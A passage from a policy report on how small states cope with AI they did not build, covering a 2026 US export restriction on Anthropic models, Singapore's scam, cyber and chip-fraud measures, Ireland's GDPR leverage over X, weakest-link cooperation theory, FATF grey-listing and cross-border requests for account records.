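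Most small states had less to lose. Singapore's government had told parliament in May that it had no access to Mythos, so the immediate loss for users there was Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days.

Some organisations could be cut off without ever having dealt with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check every tool that passes requests to the models, including sales platforms and coding software. A ministry could lose a service because its software supplier had built Fable 5 into a product, and it might not know the product used the model until it stopped working.

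### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary route

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI expected to offer them more widely within weeks and said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default.

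The restriction followed the approach in an executive order of 2 June. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

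For a small state, staged release may matter more than another shutdown. If a developer gives early access mostly to American partners, as happened with Mythos 5, foreign defenders wait longer and there is no government order for anyone to contest. A government's withdrawal of a model, by contrast, is reported in newspapers and draws complaints from allies.

The executive order gave officials sixty days, until August, to design a classified process for deciding which models it covers. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases. Because the process is secret, a foreign government that plans to use a new model can't tell in advance whether Washington will want to hold it back.

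### Is using a model an export?

Export law normally deals with items that change hands, such as when a company ships a chip, emails a blueprint or shows source code to a foreign engineer. Showing the code counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, even when it happens in California. A hosted model, by contrast, is a continuous service that anyone can call at any time. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that this mismatch is what is really new about the June letter.

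Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether export control law covers access to a hosted model, whose users never receive its weights or code. According to Mayer Brown, BIS concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

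The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model gives the technology away, because a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing because the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

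Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for carrying out a cyberattack might qualify. Even then, he argues, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, and applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June.

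A victory in court might not help small states much. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and stays private. Kessler told Congress that BIS did not need to consult other departments before sending it. A court case takes far longer than the shutdown lasted. Congress could also supply the missing authority by passing the remote-access bill.

### Weaponized interdependence

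The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks often run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system between banks and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI and describe the June directive as "a chokepoint being closed".

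A handful of firms under one government's law serve most of the world, so that government is well placed to coerce other states. But coercion is a poor description of Washington's motive here, because it means using a threat to change what someone does, and Washington demanded nothing from France or Singapore. It wanted Anthropic to repair or withdraw a product. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the restriction treated Americans and foreigners differently because of the legal tool used. Officials reportedly first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have applied to Americans too. When Anthropic declined, export control was the strongest power immediately available, and it reaches only foreigners.

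His reading explains the letter of 12 June better than the letter of 26 June. By 26 June the government was choosing among users, and it chose American ones. At the G7 summit in France that month, governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. If access depends on a list, the government that keeps the list can demand something in return for a place on it. That would be a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's full sense. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quoted Stefanie Kam, a Singapore academic who expected Washington to use AI exports as leverage against Beijing. Small states could then lose access because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

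The panopticon effect also has a parallel. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and has promised to notify US officials of significant misuse patterns. This is a reasonable way to catch hackers, and the published commitments don't give officials a right to read ordinary conversations. But a company that must obey American law still stores a foreign ministry's questions for a month.

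Woodward and Rogoyski add that coercion drives its targets to look for alternatives, as happened with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the power to deny it afterwards, so Europe, a long-standing ally, built its own system, Galileo. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* predicts that strict controls will push buyers towards other suppliers, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says those suppliers will probably be Chinese. The EU could afford to build Galileo, but a state like Cabo Verde can only change supplier or join a larger partner's project.

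### Was the order justified?

The US government had serious grounds for concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also says Fable 5 is the same model with filters. If those filters had failed broadly, anyone with an account could have used that ability. Sacks said the bypass made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. A government that receives such a warning from a credible source can't wait weeks for certainty. Christakis notes that European authorities would have felt the same pressure to act.

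The evidence that came out afterwards was weaker than the warning had suggested. When Anthropic repeated the test, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried reproduced the attack code, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that caused the alarm as misleading, according to a New York Times report that Christakis cites. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

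Many critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release but object to how this one did it. Lutnick published no criteria, so neither other developers nor the countries that rely on them could tell what might trigger another order. He also made no exception for allies. The order shut out a French engineer who defends a hospital but not an American criminal. It barred foreign safety institutes, although Britain's had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington refuses to let its own vendors cut it off like this. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process with proportionate remedies.

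The order did little damage to everyday work, because it covered only two models and access returned within three weeks. Someone who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Cyber defenders lost more, because closed models were only four to seven months ahead of open ones in cyber skills, and an 18-day interruption uses up about 9 to 15% of that lead.

The quick reversal is also poor evidence that a future order would be lifted as quickly. The shutdown hurt American customers and one of the country's most valuable companies, so the government had strong domestic reasons to end it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept both models and the pressure to lift the order would have been much weaker. Reuters reported that Dean Ball, a former White House official, told Americans in June to expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's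 models. Once developers can check citizenship reliably, an order that affects only foreigners could last far longer than 18 days.

Switching to Chinese models would not remove the risk. China also has export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it could restrict its companies' future models, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. China could cut off a hosted service about as quickly as the United States did, though it could not recall weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

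## What can a small state do at home to prevent misuse of AI it did not build?

In March 2025 the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore joined a video call with deepfakes, or AI-generated imitations, of the firm's chief executive and other senior staff. The director followed their instructions and sent $499,000 to an account the fraudsters controlled. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, the director grew suspicious and alerted the bank. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, a police unit that works closely with banks, recovered the money with help from police in Hong Kong, where most of it had gone.

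Victims who notice the fraud later can lose far more. MDDI told Parliament about a 2024 case in which an employee sent $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

A fraud like this has five steps, and a small state's own law reaches some of them much better than others.

| Step | What the small state can do | What only others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Restrict its use by domestic organisations | Train it, build in safeguards, decide whether to publish the weights |
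| Account | Prosecute a user who is in the country | Check identities, monitor use and suspend the account |
| Harmful output | Order platforms to remove or block it once it is public | Stop the model from producing it |
| Victim | Warn people and require banks and hospitals to defend themselves | Protect victims in other countries |
| Payment | Make local banks delay or freeze it | Freeze money that has reached a foreign bank |

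A small state can pass a law that applies to every developer serving its residents, but it needs a way to enforce it, such as a local office to fine or a credible threat to block the service. If fraudsters run an open-weight model on their own machine, there is no account to suspend. Domestic law therefore helps mostly once an attempt is under way, when the state can still have public content removed, payments frozen and victims protected. With hacking, there is often no public content to remove or payment to freeze, so protection depends on how well the victim is defended.

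### Power, telephones and banks

After Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Singapore concentrated on helping potential victims defend themselves. On 15 April its cyber regulator, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026). The recommended measures were mostly familiar: fixing serious flaws in internet-facing systems, requiring a second proof of identity from administrators, disconnecting exposed test systems and deleting unused accounts. For the longer term, CSA recommended dividing networks so that intruders can't move freely through them, and using AI tools to look for weaknesses. At that point, it had seen no sign of criminals misusing the new capabilities.

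The advisory was not binding, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) treated it as a sign of the baseline the agency expects. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, told financial institutions to "redouble efforts" on security and to find and fix their own vulnerabilities (Koh, 2026, *Cybersecurity alert in S’pore as Claude-maker Anthropic tests new AI model*). Ten days later, the banks' association said its members were sharing intelligence and had improved their monitoring (Reuters, 2026, *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models*).

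The demands became more specific on 5 May, when CSA wrote to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services. Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, describes what the agency expected. Each board was to commission a review that asked:

- whether the organisation's risk assessments account for attackers using AI
- whether it knows all its critical systems and outside suppliers
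- whether it can repair flaws and respond to intrusions fast enough
- whether it controls its own use of AI
- where AI could help its defence, including by checking its code

Management had to draw up a plan to close any gaps the review found. MAS also brought together the heads of major financial institutions. On 9 May K. Shanmugam, now the minister coordinating national security, said telecoms networks were at particular risk and operators urgently had to strengthen their defences, according to Sun (2026).

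The Cybersecurity Act backs the letters by letting CSA give owners directions and enforce them. The agency was also reviewing the standards that owners have to meet, because attacks now move faster. This approach suits the threat a CSA spokesperson described in April, when they said that AI tools mainly speed up existing kinds of attack. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, a power company that fixes its systems once a month is vulnerable, and a review should reveal that. But it is easier to order a board review than to check it from outside, and the letter did not go to the many small firms that have no security staff. Singapore offers those firms guidance and a shared security-officer service.

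### Scams, deepfakes and elections

Singapore has laws against fraud and deepfakes that cover both platforms and banks. The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets the authorities order platforms to remove content or restrict accounts, and internet providers to block websites. In September 2025 the police used it to order Meta to act against Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated government officials, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. Meta earns that much in about two minutes, so publicity and the prospect of further orders probably put more pressure on the company than the fine did.

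Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police tell banks to restrict a victim's account for up to 30 days at a time if the victim refuses to believe that the caller is a fraudster. This is a serious intrusion, because it overrides an adult's control of their own money. The argument for it is that in most scams the victims make the transfers themselves, so the bank sees a payment that its customer has authorised.

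A third law, the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed in November 2025. It provides for a commission that can order the removal of harmful material, including sexual images made with AI. Victims can ask the commission for help without having to wait for a criminal case or persuade the platform.

In October 2024, Singapore's Parliament passed a narrower ban for elections. During the campaign, nobody may publish realistic AI-generated or manipulated content online that falsely shows candidates saying or doing something. Platforms that ignore an order to remove it face fines of up to S$1 million. The ban first applied to the May 2025 general election, and one election is not enough to show whether it deterred anyone. It does not cover private messages, where fakes can spread without officials seeing them.

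Singapore's police figures show a recent fall in scams, but they don't separate out cases that involved AI. The country recorded 51,501 scam cases in 2024, with losses of about S$1.1 billion. In the first half of 2025 there were about 19,700 cases and S$456 million in losses, down 26% and 13% from the same period a year earlier. But cases of fraudsters posing as government officials nearly tripled, to about 1,760. Cloned voices and faces are especially useful for that kind of fraud, although many impostors need only a phone and a script.

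### Ireland's power over X

Ireland has about as many people as Singapore but far more authority over large technology companies, because many of them have their European headquarters in Dublin. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads supervision of that company across the EU.

In early 2026 this gave Ireland a role in a widely reported case of AI misuse. Users of the social network X had been asking its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. On 17 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a "large-scale inquiry" into X's Irish company. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data in this way, built protection into the product and assessed the risks beforehand. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover (European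 Business Magazine, *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*, 2026).

These questions concern how a company designs its product, which Singapore's removal orders don't cover. If the Irish commission finds a breach, it can order changes that protect people across the EU. The European Commission and Britain's data regulator had also opened investigations, French authorities had raided X's Paris offices, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Malaysia lifted its block within weeks, after X added safeguards. Because so many governments were pressing X at once, the changes it made can't be credited to any one of them.

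The Irish route is also slow. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the commission has fined companies about €4.5 billion but collected barely €20 million. A court has to confirm each fine before it is due. Courts can also reopen the orders that come with the fines. The commission fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and banned it from sending European users' data to China, but had to reconsider the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

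Ireland's media regulator faces a similar obstacle. Dina (2026) reports in *Irish regulator probes X over age checks* that the regulator began investigating X's age checks and parental controls in September, when X was already appealing against the code that sets those duties. X risks a penalty of up to 10% of its turnover.

An informal request can work faster. In November 2026 Ireland's data regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. X had good reason to cooperate, because the regulator could open another inquiry. Estonia applies the same GDPR but would lead such a case only if the company had its main European base there, and Rwanda has no comparable bloc to support it.

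### Orders for DNA

Someone who wants to use an AI model's advice to make a biological weapon may have to order synthetic DNA, which gives governments a physical transaction to police. The manufacturer can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Members of the main industry group have done both voluntarily since 2009.

No small state appears to require by law that every supplier do this screening. Singapore's controls on who may hold or import listed pathogens are a different check. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a biotechnology bill that would make screening compulsory. The bill would bind Estonia and Ireland if the EU adopts it.

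A small state could act sooner by requiring its laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The rule would cost little to enforce because the state would have few laboratories to supervise. It would be less effective against a determined buyer, who could order from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen or make short pieces of DNA with a benchtop machine.

### Chips that pass through Singapore

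Trading hubs also face outside pressure to police chip sales. The United States wants to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies, and Singapore is a convenient place for those companies to buy them under another name. Washington is mostly concerned about its own security, but Singapore may lose its chip supply if it ignores the trade.

In February 2025, Singapore police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) put the value of the fraud case at about $390 million. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that the servers in the case came from American suppliers and went on to Malaysia, and that the government said they might contain Nvidia chips.

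By July 2026 prosecutors had brought or announced charges against four people and, for the first time in the investigation, four companies. The main allegation in the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) is that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that Aperia companies would be the end users of the servers. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million.

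The charges are for lying to suppliers, a crime under Singapore's own law, and not for breaking American export rules. The two are connected because suppliers ask who will use a server partly to comply with those rules. Prosecutors have not accused the suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing (Gao, *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*). Alan Wei, Aperia's former chief executive, pleaded not guilty. His lawyers said the deals had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions, and asked the authorities to take the "regulatory flux" into account (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

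Fraud law applies to a buyer who lies about where servers are going, but a company can keep its servers in Singapore or Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet without deceiving anyone. That was legal until November 2026, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia.

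Washington closed the gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule has two parts that matter to a hub:

- Suppliers need a US licence to provide advanced chips to any overseas data centre that rents significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. There is an exemption for the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts.
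- Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The second part hurts Singapore more. As Garekar points out, it creates two classes of operator in the same city. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep importing chips for their Singapore data centres without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one. The Singapore government would probably need Washington's permission too to buy a small cluster to run Kimi K3 as a reserve, but it could rent the same capacity from an American cloud company without permission. The rule therefore makes it harder for Singapore to reduce its dependence on American providers.

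The bureau will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in its export control system. The same document formally repeals the 2025 framework, which would have capped Singapore's chip imports but which the bureau never enforced.

Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies that used a link with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that they were exploring with US officials "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, confirmed that talks were under way and that the Megaspeed investigation continued (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that American investigators gave little help with the server case despite repeated requests.

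It is too early to measure the harm from the US curbs. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) expected them to damage the region's reputation and slow its growth in AI. Data centres will have to pay for ownership checks and may lose Chinese customers. Two years of investigation and prosecution did not keep Singapore off the list, although the government might have faced harsher terms without them.

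### Contracts instead of laws

Most small states have neither Ireland's legal position nor Singapore's police and regulators. The UN Development Programme's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) examines what such governments do in practice, drawing on workshops, meetings with officials and other interested groups, and visits in eleven countries and territories. It concludes that many of the most important decisions about AI are made through purchasing, supplier contracts, software updates and the daily choices of civil servants who have no clear guidance. For example, a ministry might acquire an AI assistant because an update added one to its office software.

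Participants in Trinidad and Tobago saw purchasing as a way to control AI before any AI law exists. A contract can require the supplier to disclose how a system works, and officials can ask difficult questions while they can still refuse the system. UNDP argues that this gives governments more control than waiting for legislation, because accountability is much harder to add once a system is in use.

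The advice is sensible, but the study is weak evidence that it works. The eleven places took part in a UNDP programme, so they are not a random sample and may be more interested in the subject than other governments. Workshops can reveal problems that a survey would miss, but they can't show how common those problems are. UNDP also helps governments carry out the kind of reform it recommends. UNDP did not set out to compare countries, and the published findings do not show that places with better contracts suffered less harm. A companion study, UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), covers 26 national assessments, but UNDP carried those out partly in response to government demand, so they are not a random sample either.

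Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, is less hopeful about contracts. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, he describes data protection authorities in small island states with between one and five technical staff. A government buying a national identity system may find only two credible suppliers, and the contract is a "rounding error" to either of them. Its data may already be in a foreign cloud that it cannot leave without breaking a public service. A regulator with three employees can't test a closed system on its own, so it has to rely largely on what the supplier chooses to disclose.

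Shareef and UNDP are partly describing different stages of a purchase. Before signing, even a tiny government can decline to buy if it can do without the system or has a second offer. After signing, it has little leverage over the supplier. Shareef therefore proposes fixing the terms early. Suppliers would have to give notice before changing a model in a way that affects who qualifies for a benefit, list their subcontractors and sources of training data, and place a copy of the model with a third party in case they withdraw. He wants these terms in international technical standards so that each government does not have to negotiate them alone. Purchasing rules would not stop a criminal who uses AI from abroad, but they protect citizens from the government's own systems, a smaller task that the government can carry out.

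### Less harm, or fewer suppliers?

Evidence that domestic measures reduce AI misuse is limited. The best evidence comes from the payment step, where police can count the money they recover. Singapore's fall in scam losses is encouraging, but the government changed several laws and bank procedures at about the same time, and criminals changed their methods too. There is good reason to expect cyber defence to help, since patching removes flaws that attackers use, but nobody can count the intrusions that Singapore's board reviews prevented.

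Companies and some officials object that strict rules may drive suppliers away, since a small market is easy to give up. Google stopped accepting political advertising in Singapore in 2019 after the government introduced new transparency rules for such ads. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU only in March 2025, about eighteen months after its American launch, and the company blamed the complexity of European regulation. A company willing to delay a product for the EU's 450 million people could do the same to a single small state such as Estonia.

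But both companies withheld a product without leaving the market. Ireland has kept its cluster of technology headquarters despite €4.5 billion in fines. This is partly because of low taxes and access to the EU market, and perhaps also because companies have paid little of that money. X would still be subject to the GDPR if it left Dublin, as long as it served Europeans.

The objection is strongest when a small state sets its own rules for how foreign developers build or test their models, because compliance costs money and the market offers little in return. It hardly applies to most of the measures Singapore took in spring 2026, which put duties on local banks, telephone companies and power suppliers. These companies can't move to another country to avoid a security review.

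## Why does preventing misuse need cooperation, and are small states its weak points?

The company in Singapore got its $499,000 back because police in Hong Kong helped in time. If the fraudsters had sent the money to a country whose police ignore foreign requests, Singapore's scam laws would have made little difference. Fraudsters choose where to send the money, so how well a careful country is protected depends partly on the least careful country.

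### The lowest stretch of the dyke

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) explains when this kind of dependence arises. Everyone enjoys a public good whether or not they helped pay for it, so people are tempted to free ride, or leave the work to others. The strength of that temptation depends on how people's efforts combine. On a low island where each citizen maintains the dyke in front of their own land, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection depends on the weakest contributor. When several batteries defend a city against a single missile, only one has to hit it, so protection depends on the best contributor.

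Free riding is worse in the city, because each battery's crew can hope that another crew will do the job. On the island, a citizen who neglects the dyke floods their own house too, and no neighbour can make up for it by building higher. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who chose one after another, and the results strongly supported the theory.

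Filters on a hosted model resemble the missile case. When Anthropic improves a filter, people in every country benefit, and Estonia can add little. A small police force also couldn't match the scale of a developer's own enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, though the company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries. But a criminal blocked by one developer can try another or run an open-weight model, so the weakest filter across developers matters too.

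Hosting, chip transit and money laundering are closer to the dyke. A criminal service needs only one data centre that ignores complaints, a smuggler one port that doesn't check, and a launderer one willing bank. The comparison isn't exact, because the laxest country may have poor connections or few banks, and moving there costs money. Higher standards in most countries therefore still help even if one refuses. Economists call this milder version a weaker-link good, and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design self-enforcing agreements for it that make some better off and none worse off.

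### Ten states, one of them indifferent

In this hypothetical example, ten states each choose an effort level from 0 to 10, and the lowest level sets the protection for all of them. If nine choose 8 and one chooses 2, everyone's protection is 2. Each state loses 1 for every unit of effort it makes. Nine of the states gain 3 from each unit of protection, but the tenth gains only 0.5, perhaps because the victims of the fraud it tolerates live abroad.

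The tenth state loses 1 and gains at most 0.5 from each extra unit of effort, so it chooses 0 whatever the others do. Everyone's protection is then 0, so the other nine would gain nothing from their own effort and choose 0 as well.

The nine can fix this by paying the tenth slightly more than 0.5 for each unit of effort. If they pay 0.6, the tenth gains 0.1 per unit (0.5 + 0.6 − 1) as long as the others make at least as much effort. At full effort, the payments total 6, or about 0.67 from each of the nine.

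| What the states do | Gain to each of the nine | Gain to the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes an effort | 0 | 0 |
| Nine choose 10, the tenth chooses 0 | −10 | 0 |
| All choose 10, no payment | 20 | −5 |
| All choose 10, the nine pay 0.6 per unit | about 19.3 | 1 |

Any one of the other nine states could cover the whole 6 and still be 14 better off. In practice the compensation might be police training, equipment or access to a market, and the states providing it would have to check that the tenth state does the work.

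Now suppose that all ten states value protection at 3, so none needs to be paid. A state that expects the others to choose 10 will also choose 10, because dropping to 9 would save it 1 and lose it 3. But a state that expects any other to choose 0 will choose 0 too. Any level from 0 to 10 is stable if every state chooses it, so the outcome depends on what states expect of one another. They need assurance that the others will act, for instance from inspections or published evaluations. The group with the indifferent state also needs that assurance once the payments begin.

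Assurance is hard to provide. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when players don't know one another's costs, even the best stable outcome is inefficient. Assurance is also harder in larger groups. In a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people played a game much like this one for money. In every group the lowest effort fell to the minimum within a few rounds, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached the maximum. A promise among three neighbouring police forces is therefore more believable than one among the 108 members of FOSS.

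### Ships, mailbox banks and secret accounts

Some small states have had a financial incentive to allow misuse. Fees that would be trivial to the US government can support a tiny country's government, and the harm falls on people elsewhere. In the 1990s Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, licensed some 400 banks that shared a mailbox. Russia's central bank said that $70 billion passed through them in 1998.

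Shipping is a more encouraging case. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have about 10 million people and register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. Critics have long accused these "flags of convenience" of letting owners avoid safety and labour rules. Since 1982, though, European countries have jointly inspected foreign ships in their ports, detained dangerous ones and ranked the flags by their record. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years in the best-performing group. The European countries could enforce standards without the flag states' help because the ships had to use their ports. Owners who don't need those ports can still go elsewhere, and tankers that evade sanctions on Russian oil have moved to newer registries such as Gabon's.

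Tax havens are also mostly small, but well-governed small states are more likely to be havens than badly governed ones. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) estimates that a country with fewer than a million people has a 26% chance of being a haven if its government works about as well as Brazil's, and a 61% chance if it works as well as Portugal's. Investors want courts they can trust. A haven for rented computing would need such courts too, along with steady electricity, so it is more likely to be a rich hub than a poor island.

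Partial cooperation against tax secrecy mostly moved money from one haven to another. After the G20 pressed tax havens in 2009, they signed treaties to share bank information on request. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that depositors shifted funds to the havens with the fewest treaties and brought little home. Automatic exchange of information among more than 100 jurisdictions worked better. The EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. The largest remaining gap is a large state, the United States, which never joined that system.

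### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries that fall short but have agreed to improve. Banks and investors treat a listed country as riskier, which penalizes it even though the FATF cannot impose fines. The list works by penalizing low effort, unlike the nine states' payment in the example, which made high effort worthwhile.

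Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other troubles, so the true effect may be smaller. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing faster than other countries. It's much less clear that the laws reduce crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money.

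Small states complain that they bear most of the burden, and the evidence supports them. Of the 15 jurisdictions on the task force's first blacklist, in 2000, all but Russia and the Philippines had fewer than 10 million people. Most small states have no seat on the task force and take part only through regional bodies. Foreign banks have also cut ties with whole regions, partly because checking a few small customers costs more than those customers bring in. Pacific islands lost more than half of their links to foreign banks between 2011 and 2022, making it harder for families to receive money from relatives abroad.

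The list also did not always include the worst offenders. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies. Firms in tax havens asked for proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which has never been on the grey list. In 2024 the task force changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and now gives the poorest countries more time before listing them.

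### Has anyone found an AI haven?

An AI haven would be a place that attracts people who misuse AI because its authorities leave them alone. No researcher or police force appears to have documented one. The closest case is the large-scale fraud run from guarded compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, whose operators use deepfakes and translation tools. In 2025 the US Treasury cut Cambodia's Huione Group off from the American financial system, accusing it of laundering at least $4 billion. But the compounds developed around corruption, forced labour and easy payments before generative AI was common, and only Laos among the three countries has fewer than 10 million people.

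The Southeast Asian data centres that rented American chips to Chinese companies gave those companies a way around US export policy, but renting out chips is not in itself evidence of fraud or hacking.

One reason for the absence is that criminals don't yet need a haven, since they can reach a hosted model from almost anywhere and run a smaller open-weight one at home. They might need one if large data centres began selling access to the most capable open models without safeguards. Even then, the host country might not be small. CyberBunker, which rented servers to drug markets and hackers, operated from a former military bunker in Germany until police raided it in 2019. The claim that small states are the weak points for AI misuse is so far a prediction based on incentives, and the older cases suggest that a country's incentives and foreign partners matter more than its size.

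### A request for account records

Many small states have the opposite problem. They want to act against a suspect but cannot get the evidence. Suppose a fraudster has used ChatGPT to write messages to victims in Kigali, and Rwandan police want to know who opened the account and what that person asked the model. The user data policy of OpenAI (2026) and US law lead them through these steps:

1. The police ask OpenAI to preserve the records, which might otherwise disappear. It will keep them for 90 days and extend that by another 90 on request.
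2. They find out which company to ask. OpenAI's Irish company serves users who live in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and its American company serves most others. The suspect's home decides this, not the victim's.
3. They send a Rwandan legal order to the American company and ask for basic account details. OpenAI may comply if the order would bind a company in Rwanda and disclosure fits US law, human rights norms and its own policies. It may also insist on the government route.
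4. For the prompts and answers, they normally have to take the government route. US law bars providers from giving the content of communications to foreign governments unless an exception applies, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* explains. Rwanda's justice authorities therefore send the US Justice Department a request for mutual legal assistance, in which one state uses its legal powers on behalf of another.
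5. American lawyers check the request, often ask for more facts, and apply to a US judge for a warrant. OpenAI then gives the data to US officials, who forward it to Kigali.

OpenAI also notifies the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice or the case is exceptional, so the Rwandans need to ask for secrecy as well.

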